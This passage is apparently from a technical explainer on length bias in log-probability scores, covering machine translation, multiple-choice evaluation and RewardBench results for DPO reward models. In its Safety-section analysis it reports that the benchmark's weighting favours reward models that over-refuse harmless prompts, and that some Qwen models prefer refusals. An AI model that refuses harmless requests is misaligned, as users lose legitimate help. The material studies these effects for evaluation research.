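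Repetition is the extreme case of averaging favouring long responses. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a log-probability of −30 the first time it appears and −2 each time it is repeated, since the model can copy it from the context. The average per token is −1.5 for one copy, −0.8 for two (−32/40) and −0.38 for five (−38/100), so averaging rewards the repetition. The sum falls slightly with each copy, from −30 for one to −38 for five, so summing correctly ranks responses with fewer copies higher.

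Stock phrases have a milder effect of the same kind. An extra token raises the averaged score whenever its log-probability is higher than the response's current mean. Adding a polite closing of 15 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.2, to response A above raises its average from −1.0 to −0.66 without adding any information.

The average is less certain to rise with length than the sum is to fall. A long response full of rare names, figures or changes of subject can have a lower log-probability per token than a short one, and then the average favours the short one too. How far the average favours length depends on the texts and the model, so one has to measure it.

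### Translations of length zero

Machine-translation researchers knew about this problem long before anyone scored chat answers this way. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) notes that models that multiply word probabilities tend to favour shorter sentences, and lists dividing by length as a widely used but heuristic remedy.

The problem is especially severe for translation systems because they have to search for a probable output among all possible ones. The usual method, beam search, builds translations one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring candidates at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size. A larger beam is less likely to miss the most probable translation, so one would expect better results.

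Murray and Chiang (2018) found the opposite in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. The table shows part of their Russian–English results. BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the length ratio compares the output's length with the human translation's.

| Beam size | BLEU, summed score | Length ratio, summed score | BLEU, divided by length | Length ratio, divided by length |
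|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.2 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.3 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.3 | 1.02 |

With the largest beam and no correction, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The system had produced only the end token, which marks the end of a text.

Murray and Chiang attribute this to the model assigning probability one token at a time. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation had a score of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000 if the logarithms are natural, and 621 other candidates ranked above it at the first step. But its score was final, while the other candidates' scores kept falling as tokens were added. By the third step, the correct translation's score had fallen below −10.1. A small beam discards the empty translation before this can happen, but a beam of 1,000 keeps it long enough for it to win.

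So a small overestimate of the chance of stopping early can cause serious problems, because after the model produces the end token, there are no later tokens whose low probability could offset the error. Murray and Chiang call this a form of label bias, an older name for the same weakness in models that label sequences step by step.

Dividing by length fixed most of the problem. In one of the smaller tests, English to French with a beam of 10, it also lengthened outputs that were already too long, raising the length ratio from 1.03 to 1.06. Adding a constant bonus for each word, tuned on separate data, worked about as well as division.

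Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed the uncertainty about the search by using one that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, though it is too slow for everyday use. Each extra token lowers the sum, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can safely discard any partial translation with a lower score.

In a test on translating 2,169 English sentences into German, the most probable output was empty for 51.8% of all sentences and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. BLEU fell from 30.3 with an ordinary beam of 10 to 2.1 with exact search. In three other systems, the most probable output was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. The 25.8% came from the system with the best BLEU score under beam search, so better models seem to have this problem less often.

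Banning very short outputs did not cure the bias. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were only a little longer than the minimum. Their other experiments, on about half of the test set, give a clearer picture of where the fault lies:

| Exact search for the highest score | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, any length | 27.2 | 0.74 |
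| Sum divided by length | 36.4 | 1.03 |
| Sum, among translations as long as the human one | 37.9 | 1.01 |

The last row used the correct length, which a real system would not have. Still, it suggests that the sum ranked translations of the same length reasonably well but translations of different lengths badly. Stahlberg and Byrne regard dividing by length as a heuristic that gets the length about right without fixing the model. Ordinary beam search, at 37.0, also did slightly better than exact search on the averaged score.

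*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reviews this literature and argues that length is not the only reason the most probable translation is often poor. As evidence, it cites work that compared likelihood with human judgements at a fixed length.

This may be less of a problem when scoring chat answers, because preference pairs rarely contain an empty response and a modern chat model probably gives stopping immediately a far lower probability than a 2018 translation model did. But beam search protected those translation systems by discarding short candidates early. A summed reward has no such protection because it compares the totals of two finished responses, as exact search does.

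### Multiple-choice tests

The other early use of these scores was in multiple-choice exams. Models that have only learned to predict text often can't follow an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, so testers append each option to the question in turn and see which has the highest log-probability. For a question about the main material of the Earth's core, the model scores "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" separately, without ever seeing them as a list.

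*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that when answer options differ in length, raw sums may frequently favour the shortest one. According to *Multiple Choice Normalization*, a note by EleutherAI, the research group that develops the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, GPT-3's developers used the average log-probability per token for most tasks. For three question sets, they instead subtracted the option's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. EleutherAI could find no stated reason for choosing those three except that it improved the results.

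The current documentation, lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, lists four ways to pick an option:

| Name in the program | Quantity compared |
|---|---|
| `acc` | Sum of the token log-probabilities |
| `acc_norm` | Sum divided by the number of characters |
| `acc_bytes` | Sum divided by the number of bytes |
| `acc_mutual_info` | Sum minus the option's log-probability without the question |

The names have caused some confusion. EleutherAI's older note describes `acc_norm` as division by bytes. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) found that the program actually divided by characters, but *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, repeats the note's description. The two counts are nearly identical in English text, but a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually three, so the choice could matter if the options mix scripts.

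EleutherAI deliberately leaves the per-token average off the list because it wants results that do not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Another testing program, lighteval, has added it. The note accompanying that change, *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, reports that dividing by the number of tokens worked better than `acc_norm` for most languages other than English.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared the raw sum, the per-token and per-character averages, and the subtraction method on ten question sets, using 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where the options are possible endings of a passage, the per-character average was best for all 15 models. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, subtraction was best for all 15. Gu and colleagues think subtraction helps on such sets because the right answer may be an unusual phrase,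 such as "whirlpool bath" where "bathtub" is the more likely wording.

Length can't matter much in two of the question sets, WinoGrande and BoolQ. Each WinoGrande item has the same continuation after two different prompts, so all forms of length division pick the same answer. BoolQ's only answers are "yes" and "no", each a single token. On every other question set, the raw sum was the best method for at most one model.

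That is strong evidence against raw sums, but weaker evidence that the averages are fair. However many options there are, when dividing by character count changes the model's pick, the new pick always has more characters. So on HellaSwag, the division raised accuracy by moving picks to longer endings. Accuracy alone can't show whether this corrected a bias against longer endings or whether the correct endings tend to be long.

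Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, tested for the bias directly and found that raw sums tend to penalise longer options, while dividing by length frequently over-corrects and favours longer options instead. The size of both biases depends on the distribution of option lengths. He proposes a correction that uses an explicit assumption about how long answers are likely to be.

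*Evalita-LLM* provides a little more evidence for this. On tasks whose options differed only slightly in length, most models did worse with `acc_norm` than with the raw sum, which surprised its developers. When lengths are nearly equal, the sum has little length bias to correct, so dividing by length may do more harm than good.

In the newest comparison, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used different criteria. They looked for test set-ups in which scores rise steadily during a model's training, are well above chance and rank models consistently. For 26 models of 2 billion parameters, division by characters narrowly beat the alternatives, winning 55% of its matched comparisons. It was also the preferred choice for three larger models. Subtraction separated the small models' scores from chance well but tracked their progress poorly,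 and for the larger models it also lost its advantage in separating scores from chance.

Qian and colleagues also found that two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. One used raw sums and the other divided by the number of characters, but they also differed in how they presented the options and calculated the scores, so the reversal can't be attributed to length alone.

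Because there is no agreement on which method is better, publishing both results may be most informative. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) does this for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, on the grounds that a single accuracy figure isn't definitive when the options differ in length. A large gap between the two figures at least indicates that length is affecting the results.

### Details that change the score

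Two programs can both claim to compute "the log-probability of the response" and return different numbers, because they count different tokens.

Without the end token, a response can never score higher than its own beginning. In the French example, the fragment "It is" has a log-probability of −0.92, so it scores higher than "It is Paris.", which has −1.71. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 after the full sentence and 0.0001 after the fragment. With the end token included, the full sentence totals −1.82 and the fragment −10.13, so the full sentence scores much higher. Only the end token's probability reflects whether the response stops in a sensible place.

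Counting the end token also affects the average, mainly in short responses. The end token usually has a high probability after a finished answer, so including it raises the average for "It is Paris." from −0.43 to −0.36, but it would hardly change the average for a 500-token response. Without the end token, an empty response has no average because its length is zero. Stahlberg and Byrne added 1 to every length to avoid dividing by zero.

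Programs can leave out the end token by accident. Many pad the responses in a batch to the same length with a filler token, then ignore the filler when adding up log-probabilities. If the filler is the same token as the end token, a program that ignores every copy of it also leaves out the real ending.

The averaged score depends on how many tokens a model's tokenizer splits the text into. If two models give the same text a log-probability of −60, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their averages are −0.6 and −0.4. EleutherAI makes this point about models that agree on the probability of every possible text, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* discusses the same difficulty for perplexity, which is computed from the average negative log-probability per token.

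Even within a single model, the tokenizer can skew a comparison. It may split a rare name into four tokens but keep a common word whole. The name's first token has a low probability, but the rest are often easy to predict, so they raise the average log-probability. Two responses with equal summed log-probabilities and equal numbers of characters can therefore have different averages because one contains more names, code or foreign words.

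Counting characters avoids the dependence on the tokenizer but keeps the bias of averaging, since the penalty for an unlikely opening still shrinks when spread over more characters. It can also create a length difference between answers that have the same number of tokens. Suppose a model answers a BoolQ question with a probability of 0.45 for "yes" and 0.55 for "no". Both are one token, so "no" should win. Dividing their log-probabilities by three and two characters gives −0.266 and −0.299, and "yes" wins. Gu and colleagues noticed that some models did slightly better on BoolQ with this accidental advantage for "yes". Their standard also counts the space before each answer as a character. In this example, that would change the divisors to four and three, and "no" would win by less than 0.001.

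A response's log-probability should cover only the response tokens, not the prompt. A copy of DPO code that Tony363 (2023) posted on GitHub labels the tokens to skip with −100. A single setting determines whether the code returns the sum or the average of the remaining tokens' log-probabilities, and the default is the sum.

Forgetting to mask the prompt changes the summed score by the same amount for both responses, so their order stays the same, but it can reverse the order of the averaged scores. Suppose response C has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each and response D has 100 tokens at −0.6 each, so that both scores favour C. Including a prompt of 200 tokens at −2.0 each changes the averages to −1.86 for C and −1.53 for D. D now scores higher because the low-probability prompt tokens make up a smaller share of its total.

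Programs often limit the combined length of prompt and response and truncate anything beyond it. With a limit of 512 tokens and a 400-token prompt, only 112 tokens of the response remain. A 500-token response averaging −0.6 per token should have a summed score of −300, but after truncation it scores about −67 and beats a complete 100-token response that scores −70. Summing can then favour a long response because the missing tokens aren't counted.

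Truncation can move the averaged score the other way, since it removes later tokens, which are usually more probable. It also removes the end token, so neither the summed nor the averaged score reflects whether the response ends properly. Gu and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens for each input and report that only a few questions reach the limit. Long conversations and step-by-step solutions are much more likely to reach it, so any description of their scores should state the limit.

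## What RewardBench found with and without the reference model

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) scored 14 DPO-trained chat models with and without a reference model, using the same preference pairs from *RewardBench*, the benchmark they released in March 2024. All 14 were less accurate without the reference model. The first edition of the paper listed reference-free scoring as future work, and a later revision added these results.

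### What the benchmark contains

RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four sections:

| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a strong model, or one with a high rating | Answer from a weaker model, or one with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that does what the prompt asks | Answer that looks good but misses the point, or one with a slightly lower rating |
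| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or answer to a harmless one | Harmful answer, or needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a correct solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy on older preference datasets. The comparison without reference models doesn't include it.

The score for each section is a pairwise accuracy. In Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair is supposed to count equally. In Reasoning, mathematics and code each get half the weight, although there are 984 code pairs and only 447 mathematics pairs. A model with 60% on mathematics and 90% on code therefore gets 75%, whereas it would get 81% if every pair counted equally.

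The published Safety averages don't quite match this description. The Safety section contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 154 similar-looking prompts that a model should refuse. The published averages can be reproduced only by swapping these two counts. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, the best reward model in the revised edition, would get 90.5 with the stated counts and 92.2 with the swapped ones, and the paper gives 92.2.

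The swap favours models that refuse too much. The Allen Institute for AI's documentation for the code includes example results for a reward model that prefers the refusal for nearly every harmful request but is right on only 28% of the harmless prompts. This model would score 72% on Safety if every pair counted once, but 81% with the swapped counts.

In the first edition of RewardBench, DPO models scored by their log-ratios against a reference model did almost as well as classifiers. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct averaged 82.2 over the four main sections, and Starling-RM-34B, the best classifier, averaged 84.0. But DPO models did much worse than classifiers on Prior Sets, where Mixtral scored 50.3 and Starling 71.4.

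### How long the responses are

Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that chosen responses would be about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. Other researchers had found that rewards correlated strongly with output length. This design should stop a reward model from doing well just by picking the longer answer.

The subsets' descriptions suggest that some meet this aim better than others. In this table, only the entries for AlpacaEval Length and code come from the paper. The others are guesses based on what each subset contains.

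| Subset | Pairs | Chosen response compared with the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy and Hard (Chat) | 195 | Probably longer in most pairs |
| AlpacaEval Length (Chat) | 95 | Same average length |
| Requests to refuse (Safety) | 490 | Probably shorter in most pairs |
| Harmless requests (Safety) | 250 | Probably longer in most pairs |
| Code (Reasoning) | 984 | Often differs by only one or two tokens |

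In AlpacaEval Easy, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model that usually wrote very brief answers. AlpacaEval Hard compares Tulu 2 DPO 70B with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which also tended to be brief. Lambert and colleagues distinguish AlpacaEval Length from the other Chat subsets by the equal average length of its chosen and rejected answers, which implies that the lengths differ in the other subsets.

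Equal average lengths make length a poor way to pick the preferred response, though lengths can still differ within each pair. More than ten reward models scored over 90% on AlpacaEval Length, so they must have been using something other than length. Lambert and colleagues say that fully understanding length bias would take more detailed statistical tests.

### Accuracy with and without a reference

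The published comparison lists 14 models, although its caption mentions 10. The first four columns of figures give the change in each section, in percentage points, without the reference model. The last three give the average accuracy with a reference, the average without one, and the difference.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average with reference | Average without | Change |
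|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 | 82.2 | 64.2 | −18.0 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 | 78.8 | 62.9 | −15.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | −10.9 | −10.5 | −31.0 | +0.6 | 78.6 | 65.6 | −13.0 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 | 78.0 | 62.5 | −15.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 | 76.1 | 61.3 | −14.8 |
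| Zephyr-7B-beta | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 | 75.4 | 64.5 | −10.9 |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | −1.7 | −22.0 | −34.0 | +3.4 | 74.9 | 61.4 | −13.6 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-DPO | −5.9 | −23.3 | −23.1 | −0.0 | 72.7 | 59.6 | −13.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 | 72.2 | 64.1 | −8.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | +30.7 | −29.1 | −30.6 | +2.5 | 72.0 | 65.3 | −6.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 | 71.3 | 66.8 | −4.5 |
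| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 | 70.4 | 62.4 | −7.9 |
| StableLM-2-Zephyr-1.6B | −16.2 | −9.7 | −16.9 | +3.1 | 70.2 | 60.2 | −10.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 | 69.7 | 60.0 | −9.8 |
| Mean | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 | 74.5 | 62.9 | −11.6 |

Safety and Chat Hard scores fell for every model. Reasoning scores rose for 11 of the 14, mostly by a few points. Chat scores fell for every model except the three Qwen models, whose scores rose by 25 to 36 points.

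An average of 62.9 suggests a weak but usable reward. The section scores look quite different. One can't work them out from the main results in the revised edition, because those use different weights from this comparison. The first edition's results do match. For all 13 models that appear in both places, the mean of the four section scores in Lambert and colleagues' first edition equals the with-reference average in the table above, to within rounding. Adding the changes to those section scores therefore gives the accuracy without a reference (only Matter is missing):

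| Section | With reference: mean (range) | Without: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 85.3 (53.6–97.5) | 85.4 (80.4–89.4) |
| Chat Hard | 59.3 (46.6–69.8) | 38.7 (33.7–52.7) |
| Safety | 70.4 (54.1–83.8) | 41.6 (35.1–47.4) |
| Reasoning | 83.4 (76.3–92.1) | 86.9 (80.5–90.5) |

The reference-free score is quite accurate on Chat and Reasoning but worse than guessing on Safety and Chat Hard. All 13 models fell below 50% on Safety, and only Zephyr-7B-alpha stayed above it on Chat Hard. Scores this far below chance mean that the models consistently preferred the wrong answer. Training a chat model with such a reward would probably teach it to comply with harmful requests.

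Removing the reference model also brought the models' scores much closer together. The gap between the best and worst Chat scores fell from 44 points to 9. The summed scores in Chen and colleagues' HH-RLHF test were similarly close. This is likely because all language models assign broadly similar probabilities to the same text. The log-ratio removes much of this similarity and keeps what each model learned from its own preference training.

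### Why Chat Hard falls below chance

Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set built to fool language models acting as judges. In many of these pairs, the rejected answer is a good response to a slightly different prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a poem about autumn and the rejected answer is a polished poem about winter. A few of its words, such as "snow", are unlikely given the prompt. But the other words make up most of the score, and they may be more predictable than the words of a plainer poem about autumn.

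If a model got 80% of the ordinary pairs right and only 20% of the adversarial ones, its Chat Hard score would be 38%, close to the mean without a reference model. The paper gives no reference-free scores for the separate subsets, so this calculation only shows that the explanation is numerically possible.

The log-ratio doesn't fully solve the problem. With its reference model, Tulu-2-DPO-13B got 75.0% on the ordinary LLMBar pairs but 25.0% on a group of LLMBar's adversarial pairs made with GPT-4. Zephyr-7B-Gemma got 17.4% on that group. Still, the mean on the whole section was 59.3, about 20 points higher than without a reference.

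### The ranking of the models

Dropping the reference model also moves Mixtral from first place to fifth and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from eleventh to first. Someone choosing a reward model from the reference-free results would pick Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, although its log-ratio is 10.9 points less accurate than Mixtral's.

The rank correlation between the models' averages with and without a reference is only 0.31, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means unrelated orders. Most of the disagreement comes from the Qwen models. Without them, the correlation is 0.74, so the reference-free score gives a rough idea of the order of the other 11 models.

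Small differences in these averages mean little. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how a user got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% from the same reward model on the same data when only the batch size, the number of examples processed at once, changed. The benchmark's developers investigated and improved the handling of truncation and padding, but concluded that errors of 1 to 3% were unavoidable for most accuracy results.

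The error estimates come from classifiers, so the errors for DPO models could be larger or smaller. If they are similar, the order of the reference-free scores is mostly unreliable, because 9 of the 13 gaps between neighbouring models are below one point. About half of the changes in Reasoning are also below one point. The falls in Safety and Chat Hard are far too large for such errors to explain.

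### The Qwen models

Qwen's large gains on Chat are weak evidence for leaving the reference out, because these models started from unusually low scores. With the reference they scored 53.6 to 62.3, while most of the others scored above 90. Without it they scored 87.4 to 89.4, only slightly higher than the other models did without it.

A poorly matched reference model could explain the low starting scores. Lambert and colleagues note that Qwen's developers say only that they trained their chat models with DPO, without identifying the reference, so the benchmark's developers had to choose one. However, the Qwen models had the three highest Chat Hard scores of the 13 models when scored with that reference, which would be surprising if it were a poor match.

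Another explanation is that their log-ratios favoured short responses. This would lower Chat scores, because the better answer there is often longer, and raise scores on requests that a model should refuse. With its reference model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal for 80.5% of the XSTest prompts that call for one, but preferred the helpful answer for only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words.

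The smallest model in the family, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, shows the same pattern more strongly. It scored 87.0% on the XSTest refusals, 16.8% on the harmless prompts and 35.5% on Chat. Random errors in the reference can't easily explain a Chat score that far below chance. A preference for refusals could by itself explain the Safety results, but not the Chat score.

Whatever the cause, the Qwen results show that a log-ratio can be much worse than plain log-probability on ordinary chat answers. A log-ratio is worth checking on a few hundred relevant pairs before using it.

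### Using the wrong reference model

Lambert and colleagues also tried subtracting the log-probabilities of a similar but different base model, and accuracy fell to about chance. This suggests that a wrong reference can be worse than none, but it is weaker evidence than the 14-model comparison because they report it in one sentence, without naming the models or giving scores.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. If $\pi_{\text{wrong}}$ is the wrong reference model, then

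$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is the log-ratio we want. The second is the difference in log-probability between two models that weren't trained on the preference data, and it can easily be larger. In the earlier example, the trained model's log-probabilities were −120 for the chosen response and −90 for the rejected one, and the log-ratios were 10 and 2. Suppose a different base model gives −118 and −95 instead of the reference model's −130 and −92. The log-ratios are now −2 and 5, so the rejected response scores higher, even though the base model's log-probabilities are within about 10% of the reference model's.

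This also suggests why using the wrong reference model could give lower accuracy than using none. On Chat and Reasoning, plain log-probability gets about 86% of the pairs right, and much of that accuracy probably comes from judgements that most language models share. Subtracting another language model's log-probability removes those judgements. The remaining signal comes partly from preference training and partly from differences between two unrelated models. If those differences dominate, accuracy should be near 50%.

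It is less clear how closely the reference has to match. One of AI2's example commands scores StableLM-Zephyr-3B using its base model, StableLM-3B-4E1T, as the reference. If DPO training started from a later checkpoint, the base model is only an approximation. StableLM-Zephyr-3B still averaged 74.9 with a reference, so an earlier model from the same line may be good enough even when an unrelated one is useless. Testing several candidate references on pairs with known answers would be a sensible precaution.

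### Were the scores summed or averaged?

Lambert and colleagues warn that a reference-free reward penalises length if it is just the sum of the token log-probabilities, and they mention different ways to normalise it. They don't say alongside the results which method they used, and AI2's instructions for scoring DPO models don't mention a setting for normalisation.

Whether RewardBench summed or averaged token log-probabilities affects what the results mean, because sums favour short responses and averages can favour long ones. The pattern of section scores suggests that the developers averaged or corrected for length in some other way, but checking the code or repeating the test could prove this inference wrong.

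Safety provides the clearest evidence. A refusal is usually short, so a summed score should favour it. Take a refusal of 12 tokens. The model is unlikely to begin one, so the first token has a log-probability of −8, but the other 11 are formulaic and have −0.1 each. A harmful answer has 200 tokens at −0.5 each:

| | Tokens | Summed score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12 | −9.1 | −0.76 |
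| Harmful answer | 200 | −100 | −0.50 |

The summed score strongly favours the refusal, even though the model would begin its answer that way only about once in 3,000 tries. The averaged score favours the harmful answer, because the low log-probability of the refusal's first token is averaged over only 12 tokens.

If the chosen answer is a refusal in all but the 250 harmless pairs, a score that always favoured the refusal would be right on 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, or 66%. With the swapped counts, it would be right on 79%. A score that always favoured the answer that complies with the request would be right on 34%, or 21% with the swapped counts. The reference-free Safety scores of 35.1 to 47.4 are closer to what one would expect from a score that usually favours the longer answer. These comparisons are approximate because the first edition's section scores use slightly different weights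 again.

The Chat results suggest the same thing. In AlpacaEval Easy and Hard, the chosen answer is probably longer in most of the 195 pairs, often by a large factor, and a summed score should get most of those wrong. But even the lowest Chat score without a reference, 80.4%, means only 70 mistakes in the entire section, so that model must have been right on at least 125 of the 195 pairs.

The Safety scores have other possible explanations. Some refusals are long and apologetic and some harmful answers are brief, so summing log-probabilities would favour the harmful answer in those cases. The starting models may also have learned from examples in which the assistant nearly always helps, which would make compliance more probable at any length. But neither explanation accounts for the high Chat scores, so averaging still seems the most likely explanation.

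If the developers did average, the loss of 11.6 points isn't a measurement of the length penalty that they warn about. It may even include the opposite bias, with short refusals losing to long harmful answers. The comparison would also have changed two things at once, since the log-ratio formula uses sums. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same models in four ways:

| | Summed | Averaged |
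|---|---|---|
| With reference | The usual log-ratio | Log-ratio divided by length |
| Without reference | Summed score | Averaged score |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of the reference model, and comparing the two columns would show the effect of dividing by length. It would also help to report accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one, because an average over both can hide a length bias. The two kinds of XSTest prompt would be a good place to start, because the better answer is probably longer for one kind and shorter for the other.

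### Why Reasoning barely tests length

Only the Reasoning section improved for most models. Lambert and colleagues explain that many of its code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so length can barely affect which response scores higher.

Suppose a correct function has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −30. A bug removes one token and makes another unlikely, and the total falls to −34. The average per token also falls, from −0.30 to −0.34, so both methods rank the correct function higher. For responses of 100 and 99 tokens, the sum and the average can disagree only if the mean log-probabilities are within about 1% of each other.

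Small differences also make the comparison much cleaner. All tokens before the bug have the same context in both versions, so the model gives them the same log-probabilities and they cancel when the two totals are compared. The result then depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct token than to the wrong one, and on how that token affects the probabilities of the code that follows. Next-token prediction trains models to make this kind of distinction. The models may also have seen some of the correct solutions during pretraining, since the original problems are widely available online.

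A reference model can also assign correct code a higher log-probability than buggy code, which may explain why dropping it helped. Suppose the trained model assigns log-probabilities of −30 to the correct function and −34 to the buggy one, and the reference model assigns −31 and −36. The log-ratios are then 1 for the correct function and 2 for the buggy one, so the log-ratio ranks the buggy function higher even though both models rank the correct one higher. There is no particular reason to expect preference training on chat answers to widen the gap between correct and buggy code, and when it doesn't, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes most of the useful information.

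The mathematics pairs are a better test of length because they compare a human solution with a wrong solution from a language model, and these can differ in length as well as style. But they seem to have had little influence on this comparison. Tulu-2-DPO-70B's Reasoning score was 88.9 in the first edition and 74.1 in the revised one, while its Chat score stayed at 97.5. If the model's answers to individual pairs didn't change, the weights used to average the Reasoning subsets must have changed.

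If mathematics and code have equal weights, an average of 74.1 means their scores add up to 148.2. Code can't exceed 100, so mathematics must be at least 48.2. For the same two scores to average 88.9, code must have at least 78% of the weight. Treating mathematics and each of the six programming languages as equal subsets would give code 86%, which fits. The first edition's text already describes equal weights for mathematics and code, but its section scores don't appear to use them.

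The rise in Reasoning is therefore mainly a result about code. It shows that plain log-probability can detect small errors in otherwise identical text. Ranking two independently written programs is harder, because they can differ in length, comments and variable names, all of which affect the log-probability.

### DPO models in later versions

By the revised edition, classifiers were well ahead of DPO models. The classifier ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 scored 89.0 overall, while the best DPO model, StableLM-2-12B-Chat, scored 77.4. These overall scores include Prior Sets at half weight, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages above. Still, someone who needs a reward model and has no special reason to reuse a chat model would do better with a classifier.

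The conference version of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO results on the leaderboard and the aim of making chosen responses no longer than rejected ones. Its discussion omits reference-free scoring and the wrong-reference test, so readers need the earlier revision for those results.

RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, includes a subset in which a single prompt can have 20 or more responses. In its current instructions, AI2 still supports DPO models under the original benchmark's command and tells users to supply a reference model.

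## Length effects that remain when a reference model is used

Subtracting a reference model's log-probability removes most of the length penalty in a summed score, because a long response has a low log-probability under both models. Suppose the trained model gives response tokens a mean log-probability of −0.60 and the reference model gives them −0.62:

| Tokens | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
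|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −60 | −62 | 2 |
| 1,000 | −600 | −620 | 20 |

The summed score is 540 higher for the short response, while the log-ratio is 18 higher for the long one, a gap 30 times smaller. Even so, with $\beta = 0.1$, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 18 into a probability of 0.86 that a labeller prefers the long response, although nothing in the example makes that response better.

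### Why the log-ratio drifts

The direction of the drift depends on who wrote the response. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so we can look at one token at a time. If the trained model $\pi$ picks the next token, each possible token $v$ comes up with probability $\pi(v)$, given the prompt and the text so far. The expected log-ratio of that token is then

$$\sum_v \pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \geq 0$$

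This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, so each token the trained model adds raises the expected total or leaves it unchanged.

If the reference model picks the token, the expected log-ratio is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is never positive, so the total tends to fall. For text from a third model $q$, it is

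$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is positive if $q$ writes more like the trained model and negative if it writes more like the reference model.

Suppose every token is a choice between two equally good words. The trained model picks the first word 60% of the time and the reference model picks it 50% of the time. The first word then has a log-ratio of 0.182 and the second −0.223, which gives these expected totals:

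| Writer | Share of first word | Per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 60% | +0.020 | +2.0 | +20 |
| Reference model | 50% | −0.020 | −2.0 | −20 |
| Third model, fond of the first word | 70% | +0.061 | +6.1 | +61 |
| Third model, fond of the second word | 40% | −0.061 | −6.1 | −61 |

A slight habit of wording, with no bearing on quality, is enough to produce a strong preference for long or short responses.

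Random variation hides the drift in short responses. In the first row, the log-ratio of a single token has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the length, to about 2 over 100 tokens and 6.3 over 1,000. The drift grows in proportion to the length, from 2 to 20 over the same range. It is therefore no larger than the random variation in a 100-token paragraph, but more than three times as large in a 1,000-token essay.

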